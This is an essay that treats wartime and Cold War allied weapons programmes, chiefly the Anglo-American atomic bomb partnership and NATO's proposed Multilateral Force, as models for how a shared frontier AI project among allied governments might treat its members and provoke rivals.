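# Allied joint defence technology programmes as models for an AI project shared by a bloc

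## The question, and how a defence programme can help to answer it

Allied governments have developed weapons together since the Second World War, when British and Canadian scientists joined the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Later joint programmes include the Eurofighter and F-35 combat aircraft and AUKUS Pillar II, under which Australia, Britain and the United States work on military technologies, including artificial intelligence. In a joint programme, several states pay for and develop a weapon or technology together, whereas a state that buys a finished system from an ally is a customer and has a customer's rights.

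Several researchers have suggested that allies build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in a similar way. Private companies now build these models, most of the leading ones in the United States. In a bloc-level AI project, several allied governments would fund and oversee the work, and rival powers could not join. No such project exists, so the record of allied weapons programmes is the nearest thing to evidence about how one would treat its members and how outsiders would react to it.

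### Why a civilian project leaves a military motive in place

Advocates of a shared project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states jointly fund accelerators that the smaller ones could not afford alone. The French text of CERN's convention, which the physicist John Ellis quotes in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), commits it to abstain from any activity with military ends. CERN does collaborate with some institutes that also do military research, but a fence divides their campuses, and only scientists on the civilian side may take part. Ellis thinks the rule did much to make CERN a global centre. The rule does not affect the institutes' military research, which continues under national control.

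Plans for a CERN for AI follow the same civilian rule. In the blog post *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former policy adviser at the AI company OpenAI, defines a CERN for AI as pooled infrastructure for civilian rather than military purposes. The mission statement in *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), covers trustworthy general-purpose AI and applications that enrich society, and lists no task for armed forces.

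AI is much more useful to a soldier than particle physics is. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes this the main objection to the comparison, arguing that CERN, the ITER fusion reactor and the International Space Station could include geopolitical adversaries because they had no large military value alongside their civilian value (they were not significantly "dual-use"). An AI model that can find flaws in software has military value as soon as it is finished. A government that joins a civilian project therefore still has a military motive for wanting advanced AI, which is to gain an advantage in war or deny one to others. If the shared project will not serve that motive, the government must buy the capability elsewhere or build it, and a national military project would compete with the civilian one for chips and engineers.

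Brundage is unsure what to do about military uses and calls them one of the hardest parts of the plan. One hope in the post is that as the shared project pulls ahead, any adversary's military AI will become a smaller fraction of the world's total, which would reduce both the threat and the reason to spend on countering it. This works only if members trust one another not to run secret projects, and Brundage describes trust between the United States and China as very low or non-existent. The post also considers the opposite course of allowing defence work in the project, perhaps limited to defensive systems.

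An alliance can go further in that direction than a worldwide body, because its members have already promised to fight on the same side. Belfield rejects a joint US-China project as neither feasible nor desirable, and calls the F-35 programme a more relevant analogy than CERN for a project among American allies.

Defence is an imperfect model too. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that people will use artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can) mainly for commerce. It prefers Intelsat, a satellite communications body, as a precedent. The prediction may well be right about most uses. But a technology can earn most of its money in civilian markets and still be one that no defence ministry will do without, and the ministry's needs keep national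 projects going.

### A claim in two parts

The claim to test is that an openly military AI project run by an alliance would meet its members' military needs, so that they no longer wanted frontier projects of their own, but would also intensify the race with powers outside the bloc. The same features would cause both effects. Members can rely on the project for their defence only if it does defence work, keeps that work secret and excludes the states they arm against, and a rival has good reason to find each of those features threatening.

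Political scientists call this situation a security dilemma. What one side does to protect itself makes the other feel less safe and arm in response, even if neither wants a war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, named two conditions that ease it. The first is that defence has the advantage over attack. The second is that defensive forces look different from offensive ones, so that a state can arm itself without alarming its neighbours. Frontier AI does poorly on the second condition, since a model that finds software flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. That is a problem for a shared project limited to defensive work, because outsiders could not easily confirm the limit.

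A rival's AI is also harder to measure than its planes and missiles, which can be counted, so two governments may reach quite different views of who is ahead, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that China is currently racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but warn that it may feel compelled to if belief in a race takes hold. If they are right, an allied military project meant to win a race could prompt China to start racing.

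Opinions differ on whether an alliance would make matters worse. Belfield ranks three kinds of Western project (private, national and allied) on seven properties and puts the allied one first for being peaceful and non-adversarial, though last for feasibility. Belfield argues that several governments with a say in decisions can signal restraint more credibly than one can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) reaches different conclusions depending on the alternative. A coalition of democracies might gain a larger lead than the United States alone, and so feel less pressure to develop dangerous military applications. But it is less likely than a United Nations project to include China, and leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

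The claim that an allied project "sharpens the race" therefore needs a baseline. Such a project could alarm rivals more than a worldwide one but less than an American one, and much of the disagreement arises because writers compare it with different alternatives. This ranking is also a judgement made in advance, without evidence of how any rival has behaved. It leaves out the possibility that a rival fears a coalition more than a single state because the coalition is stronger.

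### What allies fear from each other

Whether a joint project satisfies its members depends on how far they trust the ally at its centre. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) described two fears that every ally has to balance, abandonment and entrapment, terms he credited to Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment means that an ally leaves or withholds support when it matters, and entrapment means that a state is drawn into an ally's conflict in which it has little or no interest of its own. Steps to reduce one fear tend to worsen the other. A government that backs its ally fully is less likely to lose it, but the ally may then take greater risks. If the government holds back, the ally may decide that the partnership is not worth keeping.

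Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, a study of South Korea during three crises between the United States and North Korea, argue that weaker allies fear both abandonment and entrapment more than strong ones do, because they cannot prevent the first or easily escape the second. They give the example of Japan in the late 1950s, which hosted American bases and feared that these would pull it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China over which it had no say. A small country that housed a data centre for a military AI project would be in much the same position. Abandonment would mean losing access, either because the lead government switched off the service or because it kept the best version for itself.

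There is less historical evidence of entrapment than the theory suggests. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States fought for an ally that an American commitment had emboldened to behave aggressively. That is reassuring for Washington, which could attach conditions to its promises, but little comfort to a junior partner that worries about what Washington might do.

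Snyder also linked quarrels inside an alliance to the race outside it. In the decade before 1914, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. He could do little about it because he feared that both would desert Britain if he tried to conciliate Germany. Measures that reassure allies can frighten an opponent in this way, and Grey's predicament illustrates both halves of the claim about AI. Snyder thought the problem less severe where two superpowers dominate, since each can conciliate the other without much fear of losing its allies. The same may be true of the United States and China if they stay far ahead of everyone else in AI.

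### Control, work and the right to share

Most joint programmes have a lead nation, the member that holds the core technology and has the final say. The others bargain for workshare, the portion of design and production work that goes to each member's industry, and for operational sovereignty, a state's ability to use, maintain and modify a system without another state's permission or help. Workshare brings jobs and skills, and governments can defend it at home, but operational sovereignty matters more in a war. A member may get a large workshare but little operational sovereignty, or the reverse.

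Export controls often determine how much sovereignty a member gets. These are laws that require a government licence before technology, data or access passes to foreigners, including allies. The main set for American military technology is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), administered by the State Department. Australian officials complain of "ITAR tainting", according to Bohan's *Developing Technology with Allies and Partners*, an article in a US Air Force journal. An Australian team begins work on a military technology, and the United States then joins and adds a small amount of intellectual property. The US government treats the whole technology as connected to the United States and restricts it, so the Australian developers lose much of their export market. (The United States has since loosened the rules for Australia and Britain.) Bohan also writes that the US Air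 Force will share research with allies up to the demonstration of a technology, but that the allies usually drop out once the technology goes into a specific American system.

Members of an AI project can share or withhold the model weights, a file of the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so control is more all-or-nothing than it is with aircraft. An air force that depends on a foreign supplier can keep flying its jets for a while on stored spare parts, but a ministry that uses a model over a network loses access as soon as the operator refuses service. If the ministry has its own copy of the weights, it can keep using the model without the operator's consent, though the model will become outdated without updates. The lead nation has reason to be cautious about handing over a copy, because it cannot recall it. Forethought suggests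 a middle course in which each founding member holds one part of the encrypted weights.

In *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Scott and Pan (2026) write that European and other governments are moving towards technology of their own because they fear the United States could use a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic concession. An American-led project would have to offer these governments more than access to its technology.

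### Four forms of cooperation

Joint programmes differ in how far members merge their efforts and in who has the last word.

| Form | How it works | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled secret project | Governments combine scientists, materials and money in one hidden effort | The wartime atomic bomb |
| Equal consortium | Members own the design together, divide the work and decide by agreement | Eurofighter |
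| Partnership around a lead nation | One state holds the core technology; the others pay for work, influence and access | The F-35 |
| Innovation network | Many members fund small firms and share test sites; each decides what to buy | NATO's DIANA accelerator and Innovation Fund |

An innovation network requires the least of its members, so governments can set one up quickly. Stanley-Lockman (2021) found in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* that the United States already had agreements under which allies could use each other's test facilities for a fee. Joint test sites might have been technically better, but they required common budgets and political coordination. Such a network can help armed forces work together, but it does not produce a frontier model, so on its own it can hardly replace a national project.

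Three other cases fit the table less neatly. The Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed NATO fleet that the allies debated in the 1960s but never built, would have combined common ownership with an American veto. AUKUS Pillar II has a clear senior partner but consists of many separate projects, which puts it between a lead-nation partnership and a network. The US order of June 2026 that cut allies off from two AI models involved no joint programme, so it helps to show what a customer can count on.

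### Five questions for each case

1. Who controls use? A state with a military motive wants a capability that it can call on in a crisis. If another government must first agree, the programme has met that motive only in part, however generous its other terms.

2. Did members give up national programmes or keep them? This is the most direct test of the first half of the claim. It needs some care, because a government may drop a programme for lack of money and remain dissatisfied, or keep a small one going as insurance against abandonment.

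3. What did each member get for its money? The return may be technology, factory work, early delivery or a voice in decisions. Poorer allies may not get as far as asking: Bohan notes that Pentagon rules call for equitable contributions, which some states cannot afford. Where the main return was jobs, the programme's survival says little about whether it met a military need.

4. What happened when the lead nation changed its mind? Agreements read well while interests coincide. A change of law, leader or strategy shows whether the other members had rights that they could enforce or had been relying on goodwill.

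5. How did rivals respond? They might have sped up their own programmes, tried to split the alliance, stolen the technology, sought a treaty or done nothing. This is the hardest answer to establish, because a rival reacts to an alliance's whole posture and seldom to a single programme. The best evidence is a decision that came after the programme began and that the rival's own officials or records tie to it.

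## The wartime atomic bomb: a shared project that one partner closed

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb, but it ended the war as the junior partner in an American project. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need roughly a kilogram of the uranium isotope U-235, rather than the tons estimated earlier. A committee of senior scientists reported in July 1941 that such a weapon was feasible. By September the prime minister, Winston Churchill, had approved a programme code-named Tube Alloys.

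In October 1941, President Roosevelt proposed that Britain and the United States coordinate their work or even carry it out jointly. Churchill took two months to reply and committed himself to nothing. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in the project, ranks this among his more serious errors in dealing with the Americans. The British believed they were ahead, and some disliked the idea of depending on an ally for such a weapon. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned him that the owner of a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was averse to putting himself "completely at his mercy" (quoted in Brown, *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*).

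Within a year the United States had overtaken Britain. It entered the war that December and spent heavily on its project, while Britain could not spare the steel or the skilled men for even a pilot enrichment plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, told Churchill in July 1942 that British research was "a dwindling asset". American officials had reached the same conclusion and began to withhold their results. In February 1943 Churchill complained in a telegram, now in the *Hopkins Papers*, that the American War Department was asking for news of British experiments while refusing to share any about its own. By the time the two governments reached a deal that summer, Britain's research gave it much less bargaining power than it would have in 1941.

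### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. They reasoned that pooling people and resources would produce a bomb sooner, and that it would be wasteful to build large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. The text, which the Atomic Archive reproduces as *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has five clauses:

1. Neither country would ever use the weapon against the other.
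2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would pass information to third parties except by mutual consent.
4. The US president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any post-war industrial or commercial advantage. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just".
5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would oversee the work.

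The consent clause gave Britain a veto over a weapon that the United States was largely paying for. The Americans observed it, and in July 1945 the committee recorded Britain's agreement to the use of the bomb against Japan in minutes that Bundy and Makins signed. In return for the veto, Britain accepted the commercial clause. American officials suspected that the British wanted nuclear know-how for post-war profit, and Cherwell had assured them in May 1943 that Britain's real interest was in having nuclear weapons after the war. Britain therefore already had a national project in mind when it joined the shared one.

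The committee had six members. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, sat for the United States with two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Britain sent Field Marshal Sir John Dill and the minister J. J. Llewellin. Canada had not signed the agreement, but its munitions minister, C. D. Howe, also had a seat. The committee's job was to agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes over how to interpret the agreement, subject to the control of the governments. It met only eight times in its first two years. The US Army, under General Leslie Groves, ran the project from day to day.

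In the end, the rules on information mattered more to Britain than its seats on the committee. Committee members and their immediate advisers could exchange everything, and scientists could talk freely to others working on the same part of the problem. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, however, the agreement promised only ad hoc arrangements where these would help to finish the bomb quickly. This gave Groves, who wanted each scientist to know only what the job required, wide discretion to refuse to share information.

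### What the partners did and did not see

About thirty scientists from Britain worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Almost a third of the long-term members led research groups, according to Lee. Frisch ran an experiment that helped determine exactly how much U-235 the uranium bomb needed, which made a field test of that design unnecessary. William Penney, an expert on blast waves, sat on the committee that drew up the list of targets in Japan. Other British teams worked on uranium separation in New York and California.

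These numbers were small compared with the American workforce. At its height, the uranium site at Oak Ridge employed close to 75,000 people, and the plutonium site at Hanford almost 51,000. Lee concludes that the United States would have built the bomb without British help, though perhaps not by August 1945.

Most of what the partners were not shown concerned plutonium. At Los Alamos the British worked in most divisions but not on plutonium chemistry or metallurgy. A joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal received data from American research reactors, but none from the production reactors at Hanford and nothing about how to extract plutonium from their fuel. Britain later chose plutonium for its first bomb, although its scientists had come home knowing a good deal about how the weapon worked but much less about how to make the plutonium for it.

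### How the McMahon Act ended the sharing

Churchill thought he had also secured collaboration after the war. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt signed a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, promising that full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it. Roosevelt told hardly any of his officials. Bush learned enough to be alarmed, and in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), reproduced by the Atomic Archive, he protested that the president had discussed post-war relations without consulting his own experts. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park memorandum. Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian.

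In November 1945 the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, joined the Canadian prime minister in promising "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the disagreement that followed over what this promise covered. Britain asked for help building reactors to produce plutonium. Truman answered that he had understood the words to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. His officials also disliked the idea of such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Attlee replied that Britain had voluntarily given up its own work during the war and was entitled to information that would help it start again.

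Congress decided the matter with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The Act created a category of "restricted data" that covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, and generating power from it (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). Anyone who disclosed such data to give an advantage to a foreign nation could go to prison for twenty years, or be executed if the purpose was to injure the United States. The law made no exception for allies. An international agreement could override it, but only if the agreement was made after the Act passed and had the approval of Congress or the Senate. The Quebec and Hyde Park agreements met neither condition, and most members of Congress did not know that either existed.

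British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to reports they had been free to consult. Historians have usually treated the Act as a sudden break, but Lee describes a newer reading in which it wrote into law the policy American officials had followed since 1942, except when Roosevelt's personal dealings with Churchill interfered. The record of the Quebec rules supports the newer reading. Britain's access had depended on the two leaders and the war, and by the end of 1945 Roosevelt was dead, Churchill was out of office and the war was over.

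### Britain's own bomb and the return of sharing

Before the Act passed, Attlee told the American ambassador that Britain would seek to build its own plants if it became law. At its only meeting, on 8 January 1947, a committee of ministers authorised secret work on atomic weapons. The main economic ministers were not invited.

Washington still wanted Britain to give up its veto, which had angered members of Congress when they finally learned of it in 1947. It also wanted Britain's half of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, because American plants were running short. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and most of the ore in return for exchanges of information in nine agreed areas. Even in those areas, Arneson concedes, the United States shared less than Britain would have liked. In 1951 an MP complained in Parliament that Britain had had no observers at any American atomic test since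 1947 (Hansard, 1951).

Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952. A month later the United States set off a far more powerful thermonuclear device, and in 1954 the British government decided that it needed a hydrogen bomb too. Sharing resumed in stages. In 1954 Congress allowed more exchange with countries that had made significant advances in nuclear research. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 made Americans feel vulnerable, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan took the opportunity to propose to President Eisenhower that their countries pool their efforts. They signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. In Lee's view, Britain regained access by showing that it could build bombs alone, which also gave the Americans a reason to want some control over how Britain might use them.

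The agreement is still in force and covers nuclear weapons, naval reactors and work against nuclear terrorism. The US Department of Energy, in *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country. The part on physical transfers had to be renewed every ten years until an amendment removed the time limit on 14 November 2024. The British defence minister Pollard (2025), in *USA*, a written answer to Parliament, described the agreement as "enduring in its entirety". Malcolm Chalmers, quoted in RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024), welcomed the change because a future American administration could no longer use renewal as leverage.

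The United States still has some leverage. The new wording, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials quotes in *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), requires the two governments to agree on the quantity, timing and terms of uranium transfers. The US code (GovInfo) allows the sharing of restricted data with an ally when the president determines that this will promote the common defence without unreasonable risk.

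### Would Britain have built a bomb anyway?

Britain set aside its own bomb project when it joined the American one and resumed it when the Americans ended its access. A pooled project may therefore satisfy a member's military motive only while that member's access is assured.

The dates do not fully support this explanation. British ministers authorised a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, more than seven months before the McMahon Act, according to a British Academy chronology. A month earlier Churchill, then leader of the opposition, had told Parliament that he took it as agreed that "we should make atomic bombs", and nobody challenged him, according to History of Government's *What's the context?* (2022). The wartime pause in Britain's own programme is also weak evidence that it was satisfied with the shared project, since Britain could not have built the plants during the war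 anyway.

One explanation is that Britain wanted the bomb for status, and that no terms of access would have been enough. The best-known evidence is a meeting in October 1946 where two economic ministers objected that an enrichment plant would cost £30–40 million. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, who had just had an unpleasant telephone call with his American counterpart, insisted on having a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Blick reported that British defence and intelligence figures who met decades later largely agreed that the country's nuclear decisions had always been more political than military.

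Status cannot be the whole explanation, though. TIME's *Atomic Age* reported that in one round of post-war talks, the British offered to suspend their own atomic production and leave bomb-making to the Americans for at least three years. In return they asked for a full exchange of information and for some bombs to be stored in Britain. A government that wanted the bomb mainly for status is unlikely to have made that offer. A British Academy paper on the official records also finds "scarcely any trace" of the idea that a great nation should never place its ultimate trust in others.

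The British also did not know the American war plan, although American bombers had been stationed in Britain since 1948 without any explicit agreement on their use. Brown links Britain's decision to build a hydrogen bomb partly to fear of American adventurism, since a country with its own weapons might have some hope of restraining the United States as well as deterring the Soviet Union. Snyder called this fear entrapment. Better access to American technology would not have removed it, because Britain would still have lacked the say over the use of atomic weapons that it signed away in 1948.

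Canada sat on the same committee as Britain and lost access under the same Act, yet it never built a bomb. A member that loses access returns to a national project only if it has a strong enough motive and the means to act on it. Restoring access does not necessarily end the national project either, since Britain kept its weapons after 1958. The evidence therefore suggests that insecure access will not satisfy an ally with serious military ambitions, and that even secure access may only persuade it to run a smaller or less independent programme of its own.

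Allies have recent reasons to ask how secure their access to American AI would be. The US government invokes the Manhattan Project for its Genesis Mission, which opens federal supercomputers to American AI companies. But the mission gives allies no structured way to take part, as Sofi (2026) complains in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*. In June 2026, a US order cut allies off from two AI models altogether.

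### The ally outside

Britain and the United States meant to tell the Soviet Union, their wartime ally, nothing about the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to be open about it to prevent an arms race. At Hyde Park they rejected the suggestion and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, according to the Atomic Archive's text of *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). In July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee considered what Truman might say if Stalin pressed for details. The suggested reply was that he was not prepared to take the matter further for the time being.

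Stalin already knew about the project. John Cairncross, a British official, had passed on the scientists' report of 1941. On 4 September 1943, sixteen days after the signing at Quebec, the Soviet agent Ursula Kuczynski reported the terms of the agreement to Moscow. The secrecy was more effective at keeping the project from Congress than from Moscow, and it was itself a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Learning of the bomb through spies can only have deepened Stalin's distrust of his allies, but nobody can say whether openness would have made him hold back. In 1946 the United States offered to scrap its bombs once an international agency was running the world's uranium mines and enrichment plants, but the Soviet Union refused.

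Espionage sped up the Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium design, which in Brown's judgement goes a long way to explain how the Soviet Union could test a bomb of that type in 1949. Yet the Soviet programme stayed small throughout the war, despite the spies' information. Stalin made it a top priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when he set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. The timing suggests that the use of the bomb did more to start the all-out effort than the knowledge that others were building one, though it is not conclusive, because the defeat of Germany had also freed people and money. The bomb had begun to affect diplomacy before Hiroshima. According to the diary entry in the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*, Churchill noticed at the Potsdam conference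 that Truman stood up to the Russians much more firmly after reading the report of the first test.

Stalin would probably have reacted in much the same way to a purely American bomb, but the partnership gave his spies more ways into the project. Fuchs arrived with the British mission. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, spied from the laboratory in Montreal, and Donald Maclean handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington. The Soviet Union had American spies too, so shutting out the allies would not have kept the secret. But the cases on the British side did lasting damage to the alliance. News of the spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was debating the McMahon bill, and strengthened the members who opposed any exchange with foreigners. Four years later, the exposure of Fuchs ended the small remaining chance of a new joint programme.

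## The Multilateral Force: a joint nuclear fleet that was never built

The United States resumed nuclear sharing in 1958, but only with Britain. It kept a growing stock of warheads elsewhere in Europe under American custody, and only the president could release them. According to the Wilson Center, Europeans had less faith that a president would do so now that Soviet missiles could reach American cities. France tested its own bomb in February 1960. That December, the Eisenhower administration offered NATO five submarines with 80 Polaris nuclear missiles to start a joint force, Kustnetsov recounts in *The Multilateral Force debates*. The offer grew into a plan for the Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet of missile ships that several NATO members would jointly own and crew with sailors of mixed nationality.

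American officials had West Germany mainly in mind. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, warned President Kennedy that eight more states could have nuclear weapons within ten years. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) reports that remarks by West German politicians had unnerved governments on both sides of the Cold War. A share in a joint fleet would give the Germans a nuclear role without a German bomb and tie them to NATO under American leadership. President Johnson's order of December 1964, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (White House, 1964), counted among the advantages of any agreement that it would reduce the danger of a "separate nuclear adventure by the Germans". The first half of the claim about AI rests on the same reasoning.

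The fleet had little military purpose. In June 1962 Washington told its ambassador to NATO, Thomas Finletter, to explain that the forces already planned could cover the Soviet targets, so new medium-range missiles were "not urgently needed for military reasons". They might still matter politically, and the United States would join a seaborne force of up to about 200 missiles if its allies wanted one. (The text is in the U.S. State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)*.)

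### Twenty-five ships and a rule of consent

By early 1963 the Americans had given up on submarines. Alessandrini (1963), in *Report from Alessandrini to Saragat concerning the Development of NATO MLF*, gave his foreign minister in Rome the reasons: mixed crews were hard to integrate in such cramped vessels, Congress would probably refuse to let foreigners aboard nuclear submarines, and the boats cost too much. The alternative was 25 merchant-type surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris A-3 missiles, for a total of 200 missiles. Kennedy thought the ships might be hard to find at sea, having just watched the hunt for the *Anzoátegui*, a hijacked Venezuelan freighter.

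Alessandrini, Italy's representative at NATO, attached an American paper on how the fleet would work. The members would own and direct it jointly through a board of governors with one seat each. No country would pay more than 40 per cent of the cost or supply more than 40 per cent of any ship's crew. If the force broke up, members could take back whatever they had sold or supplied to it, including missiles and warheads, so in practice the United States would recover the weapons. A member that left in the first fifteen years could reclaim nothing.

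Under the paper's two options, a decision to fire would require the agreement of either all the members or a group that included the United States. Kennedy approved unanimity as the American position in February 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He learned at the same meeting that the plan would require Congress to change the law on who could hold warheads. His advisers thought it would be much easier to win support for the force if the United States exercised its control at the top, as the other members would, and gave up its special hold over the warheads at every lower stage.

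Any member could therefore have stopped the fleet from firing. This would have done little for a government that feared the Americans would fail to act, because they could have withheld their consent. (The same difficulty arises in schemes to divide control of an AI model's weights among several governments.) The American paper allowed for a review of the voting formula in the light of experience, and Johnson's 1964 order accepted that a politically united Europe would justify reconsidering the charter, though only if every member approved the revision.

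By late 1963 seven allies had joined the Americans in talks in Paris, without committing to take part in the fleet. Alessandrini reported that all of them doubted its military value and had joined the talks mainly for political reasons. The West Germans pressed for quick decisions even more than the Americans did. Greece and Turkey wanted to contribute services instead of money. After about ten meetings, Alessandrini still could not tell what the British wanted and suspected that they did not know themselves. He argued for joining the fleet because Italy, which had failed to win a place on NATO's inner military committees, would at last sit among the countries that made the decisions. The United States did not think it needed the fleet, and the 40 per cent cap on its share would have left these governments to find at least 60 per cent of the cost.

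### The trial aboard the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*

Field Marshal Montgomery called the idea of mixed crews "utter and complete poppycock" in the House of Lords and asked how a ship could fight if its crew was part Portuguese, part Belgian and part Danish, Time reported. The US Navy offered a destroyer for a practical test, which ran from June 1964 to December 1965. Sailors from West Germany, Britain, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey served beside Americans, according to *Mixed Manning Demonstration*, a page on The Big Nickel, a website about the ship. Roughly half of the crew was American, including ten officers and 164 sailors. The captain was American too, and the common language was English.

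The N.Z. Press Association's *Mixed-Manning "Feasible* reports that the captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, returned from five months in the Mediterranean more convinced than before that mixed manning was "militarily feasible". He was hardly a neutral judge, but the ship ran smoothly under one captain, which answers Montgomery's objection. The trial could not test the harder question of whether several governments would agree in time to fire a nuclear missile. The American share of the crew also did not fall to 40 per cent, the level the Americans had originally proposed to reach in stages.

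### Objections in Paris, London and Washington

France opposed the MLF from the start. Charles de Gaulle was building a French nuclear force and withdrawing from NATO's integrated commands, and the fleet would have strengthened American leadership of the alliance. It would also have drawn West Germany away from France and closer to the United States.

The British were uneasy about German access to nuclear weapons and thought the ships were a waste. After winning the October 1964 election, Harold Wilson's Labour government proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF), made up mainly of existing or already planned forces. The outline, *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1964), argues against a new surface fleet on the grounds that the alliance could already deter a Soviet attack, and that more missiles would cost money, raise the risk of incidents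 at sea and possibly harm relations with the East. If non-nuclear allies had to own something jointly, Britain preferred Minuteman missiles already in silos in the United States.

| | Multilateral Force | Atlantic Nuclear Force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 25 new ships with 200 Polaris missiles | 64 British bombers, then British Polaris submarines; at least as many American submarines; a jointly owned part |
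| Crews | Mixed on every ship | Mainly national, mixed in the jointly owned part |
| Who could block firing | Every member, or at least the United States | The United States, Britain and (if it joined) France; members of the jointly owned part if they wished |

The ANF would have kept national crews on the British submarines. Johnson soon saw that no plan would satisfy both Bonn and London. The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss joked that a fleet nobody had created had "torpedoed another fleet that had not sailed".

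In Washington, the State Department under George Ball was keen on the MLF and the Pentagon was sceptical. Kennedy had worried that the project would collapse and discredit the United States, and he asked for a fallback plan based on consultation. By the second half of 1963 he felt that the fleet was not worth having if only intense American pressure could produce it. Johnson's national security adviser, Bundy, told him this in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, having decided that the new president had not yet heard a fair statement of the case against pressing hard.

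On 17 December 1964, Johnson forbade American officials to press for a binding agreement or to give the impression of working to a short timetable, and he leaked the order to make sure that people noticed. Disagreement among the allies seems a better explanation for the order than the Soviet protests with which Alberque connects it. The text deals with the interests of Britain, West Germany and France and does not mention the Soviet Union, and one of the protests Alberque lists, from Premier Alexei Kosygin, came six weeks after the order.

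The plan survived the order. Wilson later claimed credit for ending it, and *Killing the MLF*, a historian's study of his government, gives him some of that credit but shows that the idea had supporters in Washington and Bonn well into 1966. In December 1965, Chancellor Ludwig Erhard brought Johnson a new proposal for a "hardware" solution, meaning jointly owned weapons.

### What Moscow objected to

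Soviet leaders worried more about who would control the missiles than about how many there would be. In April 1963 the United States showed Moscow a short draft treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, with a note reserving the right to create a multilateral force. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, feared that West Germany would get the unanimity rule changed to a majority vote, which would remove the American veto, though he did not object to NATO's existing arrangements. The United States had no intention of allowing such a change, but its own proposals provided for reviewing the voting rule.

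The Soviet position was fairly flexible at first. In October 1963 Nikita Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing if a non-proliferation agreement bound West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, protested angrily and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name, while East Germany asked Moscow at least to keep up its public opposition. A few weeks later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that Moscow would sign a treaty if he dropped the MLF. Some of Kennedy's advisers had thought the Soviet Union might accept the fleet because it could create a similar one in the Warsaw Pact. Gomułka saw no advantage in that, and the Soviet government did not want to give its own allies a say over nuclear weapons.

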